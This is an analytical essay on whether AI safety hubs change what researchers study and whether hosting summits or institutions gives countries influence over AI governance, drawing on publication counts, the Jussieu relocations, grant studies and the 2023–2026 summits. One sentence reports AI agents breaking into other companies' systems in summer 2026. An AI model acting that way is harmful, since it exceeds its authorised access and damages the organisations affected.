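If a government pays to bring 25 safety researchers to its city and they continue the same projects, the move changes only where the work is done. Supporters of hubs usually hope it will also change what the researchers work on. They expect a researcher who moves to London to start on the tests that the government's institute needs, or one who moves to Berkeley to pick up problems from the engineers she eats with. A city can influence the direction of research by attracting people who already work on a topic or by persuading researchers who live there to take it up.

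The economist Robert Solow expected to make a career in statistics, but his interests moved towards economics after he began talking regularly with Paul Samuelson, whose office was close to his. Catalini (2018), in *Microgeography and the Direction of Inventive Activity*, quotes him as saying the location had "a major influence on the direction my career took". Neither Solow nor a safety researcher in Berkeley could know what they would have done with different neighbours, so finding out whether location matters requires comparing many researchers in different places.

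### What the publication counts show

The largest count of AI safety articles comes from ETO, the Georgetown observatory, and covers 2019 to 2024. ETO counts an article for every country where at least one author works. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* defines an article as highly cited if it is among the most-cited 10% of safety articles from its year.

| Country | AI safety articles | Highly cited articles | Highly cited share |
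|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 1,643 | 13.9% |
| China | 6,772 | 916 | 13.5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 313 | 12.7% |
| Australia | 1,186 | 230 | 19.4% |
| Singapore | at most 931 | 165 | at least 17.7% |

ETO lists totals only for the ten countries with the most articles, which don't include Singapore. Japan is tenth with 931, so Singapore has at most 931 and its share is at least 17.7% (165 ÷ 931). If Singapore's total were 700, its share would be nearly 24%.

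The government's efforts can't explain much of Singapore's apparent success as a hub. Nanyang Technological University has authors on 75 of the 165 articles, and Singapore had no AI safety institute until 2024, the last year in the data. Australia also has a high share, although *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* names no Australian city among the field's centres. Both results may be partly due to international collaboration, since researchers in small countries often write with colleagues abroad, and papers with authors in several countries tend to attract more citations.

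Citations also measure attention rather than topic. ETO's category is too broad to show what the articles are about, so these counts don't show the direction of research. ETO's table of the ten companies with the most safety articles includes Robert Bosch, a German engineering company, with 93, and Baidu is tenth with 76. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list, though both employ some of the best-known safety researchers. Companies and government testers also keep much of their safety work private, so publication counts omit it.

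ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas too, so it would not count the Singapore Consensus, probably the city's best-known contribution to the direction of safety research. China's total also leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

The totals also change between editions in ways that are hard to explain, so small differences between countries mean little. An earlier edition, for 2018 to 2023, had about 45,000 articles worldwide, of which 30%, or about 13,500, had American authors. The newer edition covers a later six years and has more articles worldwide but only 11,829 American ones. ETO may have changed its data or its classifier, and missing information about authors' countries could also have contributed. A steep fall in American safety research is much less likely.

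National totals also combine very different cities. Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh has 646 safety articles, more than any other organisation, while the University of California, Berkeley, has 412. Yet few people in the field would call Pittsburgh a bigger AI safety hub than Berkeley. ETO's definition favours large computer science departments, and much of Berkeley's safety work happens in non-profits outside the university.

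### No study of topics by city

No published study appears to compare the topics of AI safety research across cities. Two studies include parts of what such a comparison would need.

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared research by topic and did not examine location. They used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from more than 102,000 papers at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety included subjects such as deceptive behaviour and the supervision of powerful systems, and ethics included subjects such as fairness and accountability. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. A small number of people connected the two fields, and the figure rose to 90.7% when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network.

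A newcomer's first collaborators may largely determine which half of the field she works in. If nearly all of a city's researchers belong to one half, moving there could influence her choice of topics even if nobody tries to persuade her. But Roytburg and Miller did not record where authors worked, so this is a guess. Conference papers usually list authors' employers, so someone could easily add cities to the same data. The sample would still miss the preprints and blog posts where a lot of safety research first appears, because Roytburg and Miller included only conference papers.

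In *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026) studied collaboration between countries but did not look at safety topics. Using nearly two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021, they compared how much countries worked together with how much one would expect from the amount of international research each does. Collaboration between the United States and China fell increasingly below the expected level. Britain moved closer to the United States and away from China, and Singapore did the opposite.

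That is awkward for Singapore, which presents itself as neutral ground, although the data end before it hosted its first safety meeting in 2025. The study suggests that a researcher in Singapore will tend to have different collaborators from one in London. Different collaborators might bring different topics, but Gallo and colleagues measured only who worked with whom and who cited whom.

### Laboratories that had to move

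The best evidence that neighbours change what scientists study comes from the removal of asbestos at the Jussieu science campus in Paris. In 1996, after a report on asbestos and cancer, the French government banned the material from public buildings, including Jussieu's, which were full of it. Over the next 17 years, a separate agency cleared the buildings in stages and moved laboratories around the campus, often at short notice and with little regard for whom the researchers wanted as neighbours.

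The main difficulty in studying location is that scientists usually choose to be near people they already want to work with, so collaboration between neighbours proves little about the effect of location. Jussieu avoids this problem because asbestos forced the moves that determined which laboratories became neighbours. Catalini compared 383 pairs of laboratories that ended up in the same building with pairs that did not, before and after the moves. The new neighbours had not collaborated more than the other pairs before the moves, which is good evidence that they had not arranged the moves themselves.

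Two laboratories were 3.5 times as likely to write a paper together once they were in the same building. The absolute increase was small, about 1.5 percentage points, because only about 0.4% of all pairs collaborated in any given year. In a typical year, nearly all the pairs that had come to share a building still published nothing together.

Catalini's result on research direction is more relevant here. For each pair of laboratories, he measured how much their papers cited the same earlier work, excluding papers they had written together. This overlap grew after two laboratories became neighbours, but only two or more years after the move. It gradually shrank after moves separated neighbouring laboratories, although they kept collaborating about as much as before.

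The separated laboratories suggest that a few months in a hub may not be enough to redirect someone's work. Little had changed at Jussieu after five months, which is as long as Constellation's Astra fellows spend in Berkeley. A short visit may still start a collaboration. Catalini cites an experiment by Boudreau and colleagues that put scientists from the same university in a room for 90 minutes, which made them 75% more likely to apply jointly for a grant. Clancy, who reviews research on innovation in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun*, likewise concludes from this sort of evidence that being close matters a great deal for starting a working relationship and much less for keeping it going.

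The laboratories Catalini studied were all on the Jussieu campus, on average 170 metres apart and never more than about 450 metres. If scientists can fail to find each other at that distance, putting two safety organisations in the same city will not achieve much by itself. Shared buildings such as Constellation or LISA are the part of a safety hub that most resembles Jussieu. Anthropic's and OpenAI's new London offices are in the same district, but staff from one company presumably can't freely enter the other's office.

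Most of the gain from becoming neighbours came from pairs of laboratories with less in common. Pairs that used similar keywords before the moves gained little, probably because they already knew about each other from conferences and journals. The estimates for both groups are rough. Two interpretability researchers in Berkeley who read the same forum resemble the pairs that gained little. Seating one of them beside a virologist, or beside someone from the ethics camp that Roytburg and Miller found to be distant from safety research, would be more likely to change what they work on.

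### Influence within an institution

A survey across many universities supports the same conclusion. For *Being Together in Place as a Catalyst for Scientific Advance* (2021), Duede, Teplitskiy and colleagues contacted scientists and scholars in 15 fields about papers they had published in 2015. They asked each person to rate the influence of two works the paper cited, from 1 (the paper would have been much the same without the work) to 5 (the work had motivated the whole project). The answers covered about 12,000 works.

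Works by people at the author's own institution had much more influence, especially when they were on a different subject. Duede and colleagues measured how similar two papers were from their titles and abstracts. In their model, sharing an institution multiplies the odds of a higher influence score by

e^(2.156 − 1.131*s*)

where *s* is the similarity of the two papers, with 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. At *s* = 0 this gives the headline figure of 8.63. To see how large that is, suppose that 10% of authors would have given a work one of the higher scores. Multiplying the odds by 8.63 raises that to about 49%. At *s* = 0.5 the multiplier falls to 4.9, and at *s* = 1 to 2.8. Most papers cite work that resembles them, so the lower multipliers are more typical.

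Distance mattered only at short range. Influence was much weaker between people at different institutions in the same city than between colleagues at the same institution. It was also weaker within a single department than across the rest of the institution, presumably because close colleagues rarely surprise one another. This is discouraging for city governments, because the benefit that supporters claim for cities appeared in this survey mainly inside universities.

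The effect may be smaller than it appears. Researchers have to cite the standard works in their own subject whether or not those works influenced them, but they may cite a colleague in another department only when that colleague's work mattered to them. This would make such colleagues look unusually influential even if proximity had no effect. Duede and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't ask about works people had read but not cited. Between 13% and 34% of those invited responded, depending on the field.

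The 15 fields did not include computer science; the nearest were telecommunications and electrical engineering. AI researchers read new papers online within days, wherever they live, so location may affect their reading less than it does in those fields. Even the surveyed authors had found 64% of the works they cited through a database search and only 5% through a presentation or class. But safety researchers also want information that isn't in published papers. They might want to know which experiments failed at a developer last month, for example, and they can't look that up in a database. For this kind of information, location could matter more in AI safety than in oncology.

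### Inventors in large clusters

Economists have done more research on whether clusters raise output than on whether they change what people work on. One of the best-known findings, by Moretti, is that inventors patent more in larger clusters. Even if this is right, it is weak evidence that clusters change what inventors work on, because it concerns only the number of patents. A chip designer who moves from Boise to San Jose and files five patents a year instead of three might be designing the same chips.

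Moretti's finding that larger clusters make inventors more productive may also be wrong. Larger clusters are associated with more patents, but perhaps only because talented inventors choose to live in them. Moretti used two methods to rule out explanations of this kind. One was an event study, which follows people before and after a move, and the other used an instrumental variable, a measure that should change the size of a cluster without affecting an inventor's output in any other way. Wiebe (2026) reworked the analysis in *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* and argues that the event study used the wrong model and that the instrumental variable contained a coding error.

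Wiebe reports in *The Effect of High-Tech Statistical Analysis on the P-values of Top Researchers* (2026) that correcting both problems left no clear effect. The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's paper, has accepted the criticism as a comment. In *Moretti replication published in AER*, Wiebe counts ten problems but considers eight relatively minor.

This weakens the reply to Duranton's scepticism about clusters. Large clusters may still have an effect, because a study can miss a real one. But a government that wants to justify a safety hub by its effect on output should no longer cite Moretti's paper as if the matter were settled.

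Clancy reports a finding on patents that is more relevant to what people work on. People who live in the dense parts of cities tend to work on a more varied mix of technologies. That may be because they meet people from many industries, in which case an AI safety hub would benefit from being in a large city with many industries, such as London. It could equally be that people with broad interests like living in dense areas.

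### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

A government that wants to influence what researchers study can pay them to change topics where they are instead of moving them. Myers has estimated what this costs for biomedical scientists in the United States. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most of the country's public medical research, sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites scientists to apply.

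Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning an NIH grant differed because of the agency's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH wanted. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the scientists apparently did the work the grant required and then moved away from its topic.

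He also estimated how much money it takes to make a change of topic worthwhile, using the amount each competition offered, how closely each scientist's earlier work matched the topic, and whether the scientist applied. He inferred that a scientist would change 30% of her work only if she expected to receive about $4 million, which is much more than any common NIH grant provides.

Most applicants therefore come from nearby subjects. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a competition's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile. More money also attracted more applicants, but its effect was much smaller.

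Targeted grants may still be good value, even if a funder pays a lot for a small change in research direction. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) adds in its abstract that the extra cost may be more than offset because more productive scientists pursue these grants.

The $4 million figure is probably too high for AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, new animals and differently trained staff, whereas a machine-learning researcher can often study a new question with the same computers and much of the same code. Many safety researchers are also young and have less of a reputation to lose by switching. But some obstacles are the same in any field. A professor with six doctoral students working on image recognition can't easily tell them all to study deception instead.

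### The Alignment Project

Besides hosting researchers, Britain has tried to use funding to influence what safety researchers work on. Its Alignment Project, led by the UK AI Security Institute, funds research in Britain and abroad on keeping AI systems under human control and making them do what people intend. It began in July 2025 with £15 million from backers including Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. Applicants could ask for up to £1 million, plus computing time.

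The British government announced the fund's first awards in February 2026, to 60 projects in eight countries. By then the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Its topics include familiar safety subjects, such as interpretability and the control of AI systems that might not cooperate, as well as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. The organisers evidently want to attract people from disciplines outside AI safety.

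The largest grant, about $1.3 million, is a third of what Myers's biomedical scientists would want for changing their research by 30%. If his estimate applied to mathematicians, the project would mostly recruit people whose work was already close to AI safety. It could still succeed, because some complexity theorists study how a weak computer can check the answers of a much more powerful one, which is close to the problem of supervising an AI system more capable than its supervisors. These theorists may need only a new set of examples and a few months of reading to move into AI safety.

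A grant like this separates the effect of money from the effect of location. If a theorist in another country takes the money, stays at her university and begins publishing on alignment, lunches with researchers in London did not cause her change of subject. The project could learn more by using Myers's method, following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant and checking in five years which of them still work on alignment. Myers's results suggest that many of the winners will have returned to their old subject.

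Moving researchers may be a cheap way to change what they study, compared with these sums. Open Philanthropy's published grants to LISA total about $3.4 million, less than Myers's estimate of the cost of changing 30% of one biologist's work. If sharing LISA's office changed what even a handful of residents chose to study, the grants were cheap by that standard. But most residents had chosen AI safety before they got a desk, so any change was probably from one safety topic to another.

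Location, like money, seems to change what scientists work on only temporarily. The NIH winners returned to their earlier topics after a few years, and the Jussieu laboratories' research diverged once they stopped being neighbours. A funder should therefore expect to keep paying for the grants or the rent.

### A machine near Oxford

A city's research can change direction even if none of its residents changes topic. The Diamond Light Source, a large machine near Oxford, produces intense beams of light that scientists use to study materials and proteins. Helmers and Overman (2017), in *My precious! The location and diffusion of scientific research*, compared its site with the runner-up to examine how the decision to build it there affected where British scientists did related research.

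Related research increased near the machine. In *Where top science gets done*, Helmers and Overman attribute the increase to new scientists rather than existing ones who relocated. On this evidence, a major facility affects the direction of local research mostly through people at the start of their careers. The machine also strengthened the London, Oxford and Cambridge triangle, which was already strong.

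London's testing institute could work in a similar way. A doctoral student choosing a topic at a London university in 2026 may pick one related to testing models for dangerous abilities because she knows a well-funded employer nearby does that work. Her supervisor, who has spent 15 years on something else, may never change topics. The comparison is limited because a scientist usually has to bring or send her sample to the machine, whereas a researcher in Toronto can test a released model from her desk. Only work on secret or unreleased models depends on access to a particular site in the same way.

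### How to test it

Someone who wanted direct evidence could start with the share of a city's safety papers that are about evaluations, meaning tests of what models can do or how they behave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government opens a testing institute in a city, and that over the next five years the share of evaluation papers there rises from 20% to 35%. In similar cities without an institute it rises from 18% to 27%. Then

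- change in the hub: 35 − 20 = 15 points
- change in the comparison cities: 27 − 18 = 9 points
- estimated effect of the hub: 15 − 9 = 6 points

Evaluations became more popular everywhere, so only 6 of the 15 points can be attributed to the hub. Economists call this a difference-in-differences estimate, and Catalini used a version of it at Jussieu.

The 6 points still combine newcomers with residents. To separate them, the researcher counts the hub's papers again, leaving out everyone who arrived after the institute opened. If the share among the remaining authors rose from 20% to 31%, residents account for 11 − 9 = 2 of the 6 points and newcomers for the other 4. The newcomers' 4 points may only reflect work that moved from other cities. Only the residents' 2 points suggest that being in the hub changed what researchers chose to work on.

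The comparison cities also have newcomers, and the researcher has to leave them out in the same way. If the share among long-term residents there rose by only 7 points, the effect on the hub's residents is 11 − 7 = 4 points, twice the earlier figure. A doctoral student who grew up in the city and starts publishing after the institute opens has neither moved there nor changed her topic. The evidence from Diamond suggests there may be many such students, so they should probably have their own category.

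The estimate also assumes that, without the institute, the hub's share would have changed as much as the other cities' shares did. But a government may well put its institute where evaluation research is already growing quickly. The usual check is to compare the cities' trends in the years before the opening. If the hub's share was already rising faster than the others, the 6 points may be a continuation of that trend.

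Money could produce the same pattern. If the institute also gives grants for evaluation research and most go to local universities, residents would change topic because of the grants, and might have done so even if they lived in Aberdeen. Comparing grant holders in the hub with those elsewhere would help separate the effect of funding from that of location, which is another reason to keep good records of the Alignment Project's 60 teams.

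The estimate will also be too low if the institute publishes a good method and researchers in the comparison cities adopt it, because their share rises too. Publication habits can bias the estimate in either direction. The institute's testers may keep their most sensitive results secret, which makes the hub's share look too small. A local academic who used to call her work "robustness" may start calling it "evaluation" because officials like the word, which raises her share even though her work hasn't changed.

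The most serious problem may be that there are too few papers. With 200 papers in each of the four groups (the hub before and after, and the comparison cities before and after), the estimate would typically be off by about 6 points by chance alone, as much as the whole effect. Distinguishing a 2-point effect among residents from zero with reasonable confidence would take about 7,200 papers in each group, or nearly 29,000 in total. Roytburg and Miller found only 2,874 papers purely on safety worldwide, at 12 conferences over six years. Even a careful study of published papers would therefore probably miss a change of this size, and a government that reported one would almost certainly be treating noise as evidence.

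It would be more practical to study individual researchers and where they sit. Shared offices such as LISA and Constellation could assign desks by lottery, at almost no cost, and record what each resident plans to work on when she arrives and what she is working on two years later. The lottery would make neighbours random, as the asbestos removal did in Paris, and asking residents about their plans would reveal changes that never reach a published paper. An office with 100 residents might still be too small to detect a modest effect, but several offices could pool their results.

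## Whether hosting gives a country influence over AI governance

In November 2023, ministers and officials from 28 countries met at Bletchley Park, north of London, and spent two days on the subject their British hosts had chosen. Fifteen months later, at the third summit in the series, Britain refused to sign the French hosts' statement. A host can evidently set an agenda, though perhaps only while it is the host. Its influence might last longer if foreign governments copy an institution it has built, or if it wins the right to host a permanent body and shapes that body's work through its staff and location.

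In each case, hosting gave the country influence only if other governments did something they would not have done otherwise, and high attendance alone does not show that they did.

### Four summits

| Summit | Main topics | Signatories | Main promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Dangers from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A shared scientific report; government tests of new models |
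| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusion | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | 16 companies to publish plans for severe risks |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Public-interest AI, jobs, innovation, trust, global governance | About 60 countries, including China and India but not the US or Britain | A fund for public-interest AI; work on AI's energy use |
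| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, skills, growth, safe and trusted AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and Britain | Voluntary sharing of tools and knowledge; companies to improve tests in more languages |

The Bletchley Declaration was mostly about the most capable general-purpose models. It warned that people could misuse them, particularly in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and that their makers might fail to control them. The Seoul summit covered innovation and inclusion as well as safety, but it produced the most specific safety promise of the series. Sixteen companies said they would publish how they manage severe risks, and would not develop or release a model if they couldn't keep those risks below limits they had set. In Paris, safety was part of one of five themes, and JD Vance, the American vice-president, said he had come to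 talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. In New Delhi, safety was one of seven themes. Between Bletchley and New Delhi, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the promises about dangerous models became vaguer.

The hosts seem to have caused much of this change. In October 2024, Araujo and colleagues wrote that France had turned the "AI Safety Summit" into an "AI Action Summit" because France gave more weight to innovation. This was before Donald Trump's re-election, so France can't have been responding to it. They also noted that AI policy discussions in India focused mostly on health, education and agriculture. More than a year later, India held a summit with roughly that focus.

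World politics had more effect on who accepted the result. Trump's administration would probably have rejected a strong safety text from any host. Britain objected that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and said too little about national security. A British summit in February 2025 probably wouldn't have had "safety" in its title either, since Britain removed the word from its own institute's name the week of the Paris summit.

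Later events in Paris also suggest that the host matters less than circumstances do. The city's summit had moved away from safety. Less than two years later, on 9 November 2026, governments, researchers and some of the largest AI companies pledged in the Paris declaration to test the most powerful models for dangerous abilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*). The pledge followed a summer in which AI agents had broken into other companies' systems.

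India's experience also suggests that a summit's agenda doesn't last long after the meeting. The New Delhi summit gave developing countries' concerns more prominence than any earlier summit had. Around the time of the UN meetings that September, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, was still urging those countries to use their platforms so that their concerns "do not get deprioritised" (Outlook India's *'Need Greater Inclusion': Jaishankar As World Leaders Seek Global Oversight*).

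The Bletchley summit gave Britain something more lasting, because governments there agreed to back a scientific review led by Yoshua Bengio, which became the International AI Safety Report. New editions came out shortly before the Paris and New Delhi summits, so governments kept receiving evidence on dangerous models even when the host wanted to discuss other subjects. The next summit is due in Switzerland in June 2027, according to Krone. If the Swiss want to influence what governments discuss in 2029, commissioning a similar review would help more than arguing over the wording of a declaration.

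### Copying the British institute

Britain's institute began as a taskforce in April 2023. By October 2024, the United States, Japan, the EU, Singapore, Canada and France had something comparable.

Araujo and colleagues group the British, American and Japanese institutes together. All three were technical bodies inside government with a clear remit for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They write that the process leading to Bletchley "heavily influenced" all three. This is the best evidence that a host's institution spread to other countries, but it is a judgement by informed observers who did not try to explain why the institutes had appeared. Japan, for instance, set up its institute three months after Bletchley, but it had also led the G7's work on AI rules in 2023 and had its own reasons to want an institute.

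The other cases are weaker. The EU had been designing an institution to govern AI since 2021, and its AI Office is a regulator. Singapore gave new duties to an existing research centre.

The British model was easy to copy because a minister could announce a testing body without passing a law or confronting a company. The Bletchley and Seoul summits gave several ministers an occasion to do so. The copies could also have much less funding. By October 2024, Britain had committed around £100 million to its institute, many times what the American one had.

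Later hosts adopted the model too. South Korea opened an institute in November 2024, six months after its summit. France and India both announced national institutes in the last days of January 2025, shortly before the summit that France hosted and India co-chaired. A government about to host the world's AI ministers may not want to be the only one there without an institute. If so, hosting a summit influences the host's own policy at least as reliably as it influences the policies of the countries that attend.

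The institutes' names then changed for reasons that had little to do with any host. Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from theirs in 2025, while Singapore and Japan kept it. Britain made the change first, but it may have been trying to please the new American administration, so the United States didn't necessarily follow Britain's example.

The institutes also have an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members. In December 2025 it replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Other governments adopted Britain's practice of having government scientists test models with the developers' consent. Britain was less successful in persuading them to keep describing the purpose as safety, and it stopped using that description itself.

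### Has anyone used the Singapore Consensus?

Singapore hoped for a quieter kind of influence, over what researchers study. The clearest later use of its 2025 Consensus is the 2026 edition, which Singapore also hosted. No funder or testing institute appears to have said publicly that it changed its spending because of either document.

Similar priorities elsewhere are weak evidence of Singapore's influence. Britain's Alignment Project began three months after the first Singapore meeting and funds work on the control of AI systems, one of the three areas in the Consensus. But the drafters in Singapore had used the British institute's research agenda as a source, so the institute may well have influenced the Consensus rather than the reverse. Later editions of the International AI Safety Report would probably resemble the Consensus even if nobody in Singapore had influenced them, because the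 drafters started from that report and Bengio worked on both.

A better test would be to find a priority that appeared in the Consensus before anyone was funding it and see whether grants followed. But the drafters deliberately looked for points on which people already agreed. A grant officer can usefully cite such a document to defend a decision, but it is unlikely to have given her the idea.

### What a permanent seat brings

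Hosts usually expect more influence from a permanent headquarters than from a summit. An organisation that stays for decades will hire some local people, and its senior officials will meet the host's ministers socially. The host's views could plausibly influence those officials.

Political scientists and economists have paid more attention to the nationality of international officials than to where organizations have their headquarters. In *Who runs the international system?* (2019), Paul Novosad and Eric Werker examined who held the most senior posts in the UN Secretariat over about 60 years. Small, rich democracies such as the Nordic countries held the most posts relative to their size. Countries tended to hold more senior posts if they were more democratic, spent more on diplomacy, or had more economic or military power, even after the researchers adjusted for how well qualified each country's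 candidates were likely to be.

One of Novosad and Werker's results bears on the effect of hosting, though they did not set out to test it. American influence in the Secretariat declined over the period, even though the Secretariat was based in New York for nearly all of it. The Nordic countries did best, though none of them hosted a main UN seat. A foreign ministry that wants its citizens in senior posts should probably fund diplomats before it funds a building.

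Holding senior posts in an agency also doesn't necessarily mean shaping its policy. Vienna has hosted the International Atomic Energy Agency, the model for Austria's proposed AI centre, since 1957, though no Austrian has ever led it. Austrians voted against nuclear power in 1978, and their governments have opposed it ever since, while the agency has continued to promote its peaceful use. Hosting may have brought Austria considerable prestige and many jobs, but it evidently didn't lead the agency to adopt Austria's view of nuclear power.

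The European Medicines Agency's move would allow a fairer test. Amsterdam beat Milan by the drawing of lots, so prior influence didn't decide between them. If, to use invented numbers, the Dutch share of the agency's staff rose by seven percentage points after the move and the Italian share by one, hosting would seem to have added about six points to the Dutch share, or 54 of the agency's roughly 900 posts. A single case would be weak evidence, and many of the 54 might be support staff. To find out whether the Dutch had also gained influence over policy, a researcher would have to check whether the agency's decisions had moved towards positions held by the Dutch government but not the Italian one.

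### The September 2026 declaration

On 21 September 2026, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the Finnish-Norwegian declaration alongside the UN General Assembly in New York. It calls on companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and to give independent evaluators enough access, and on governments to share reports of serious incidents. Its most ambitious request is that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed" (President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026)).

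*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) counts 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) gives 21 countries, possibly because Finland's president and prime minister both signed. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. More than 30 states had joined by 28 October, according to *Maia Sandu convoacă Consiliul Național de Securitate* (Deschide.md).

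The declaration is not binding. It creates no agency and does not specify the thresholds that would trigger action (Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026)). Its two sponsors also lean towards different forums. Stubb would personally like a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but has left the form open to avoid putting off governments that distrust the UN. Støre thinks the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027, and the G7 could be more focused forums for advancing the discussion (InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026)).

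The text does not specify a seat for the institution, and Austria's proposal for Vienna appears to be the only public bid so far. Alexander Pröll, an Austrian state secretary, presented it on 28 October at an online follow-up meeting. Leaders from 31 countries took part, and experts from interested states will study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. Krone names Switzerland as the competition but does not report a Swiss bid.

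Austria's plan is smaller than what the declaration describes. The centre could provide technical expertise on evaluating models, on standards and on measures to build trust between states, according to APA-OTS's *Nobelpreisträger Geoffrey Hinton begrüßt Österreichs Vorstoß für KI-Zentrum in Wien* (2026), a release from the Austrian chancellery. These functions would not let it inspect a data centre or summon governments when a model becomes too dangerous. A modest centre would be easier to found, but its host would have influence over fewer matters. Geoffrey Hinton praised the initiative as a contribution to international cooperation, but he did not say that Vienna was a better site than Geneva.

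The Austrian Greens' digital spokesman, Süleyman Zorba, said hosting the centre in Vienna was a good idea but that the government should meet its existing obligations first. Austria was more than a year late in setting up the supervision that the EU's AI Act requires, according to APA-OTS's *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker* (2026). This matters for influence because a country with few officials who know how to assess an AI system will have few candidates for the new centre's technical posts, and the centre would have to fill them with people from London or San Francisco.

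Austria may gain more influence from the UN Security Council seat it has won than from hosting, because the seat comes with a vote and hosting does not. Its two-year term starts in January 2027, and it plans to make the regulation of AI weapons a priority on the Council.

### Who owns the models

Sceptics think hosting matters very little, because the countries that control the strongest models and the chips needed to train them can ignore everybody else. Their best evidence is the American order of June 2026. A member of the Dutch parliament asked whether Dutch and European users had abruptly lost access to a frontier model because of a purely American decision, with no European say and no right of appeal. Aerdts (2026), the state secretary responsible, answered yes, and added that all users had lost access. The Netherlands hosts the International Court of Justice and many other international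 bodies, but hosting them did not protect its users' access to the model.

Two members of that parliament had already proposed, four days after the order, that the government work with European partners on computing power, research and talent for frontier models, so that access would not depend on other countries' decisions (Klos and Dassen's *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen* (2026)). In July the Dutch government joined Pax Silica, the American-led alliance on AI and chips, saying that this would help the country keep its leading role in the chip sector (Government of the Netherlands' *The Netherlands joins Pax Silica alliance* (2026)). Because the Netherlands makes machines that every chip factory needs, it has bargaining power that a country can't get from hosting conferences alone.

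Even Finland, which launched the declaration, seems half persuaded that hosting brings influence. In a letter before an EU summit on AI, Finland and Estonia called investment in European frontier models a foundation of Europe's influence over the future of AI, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. They also wanted Europe to be able to assess the most advanced models independently. The United States and China, the two powers that matter most, don't need a host to bring them together. Their senior leaders met the day before the declaration and pledged further talks on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

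The host often decides who attends a summit, although the sceptics are right that it can't make a developer do anything. Rishi Sunak invited China to Bletchley despite objections from within his own party, and a different prime minister might not have done so. China's signature on the declaration made it much harder to dismiss the dangers of frontier AI as a Western worry. The host's officials also tend to draft the text, as Singapore's helped to do for the first Consensus.

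A host can also abuse its power to refuse entry, within limits. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, who wanted to address the General Assembly in New York. The Assembly moved its debate to Geneva and heard him there. So a host that keeps people out may lose the meeting if most members object and another city can hold it. This is one reason for small countries to want a second city that could replace the main host.

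A country can also bring governments together without hosting a headquarters. Finland and Norway launched their declaration in New York, although the United States did not sign it, and held the follow-up online. They had the time of a president and a prime minister, good relations with many governments, and a subject that had become urgent over the summer. Vienna's bid exists because of their initiative.

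A permanent seat would matter more in the emergency the declaration describes, when a model crosses a dangerous threshold and states have to respond within days. Ministers could talk by video, but specialists reviewing secret test results together would probably have to be in the same secure room. Those who already lived in the city could start that evening. The others, some of whom might be Chinese, would have to wait for the host state to issue their visas.
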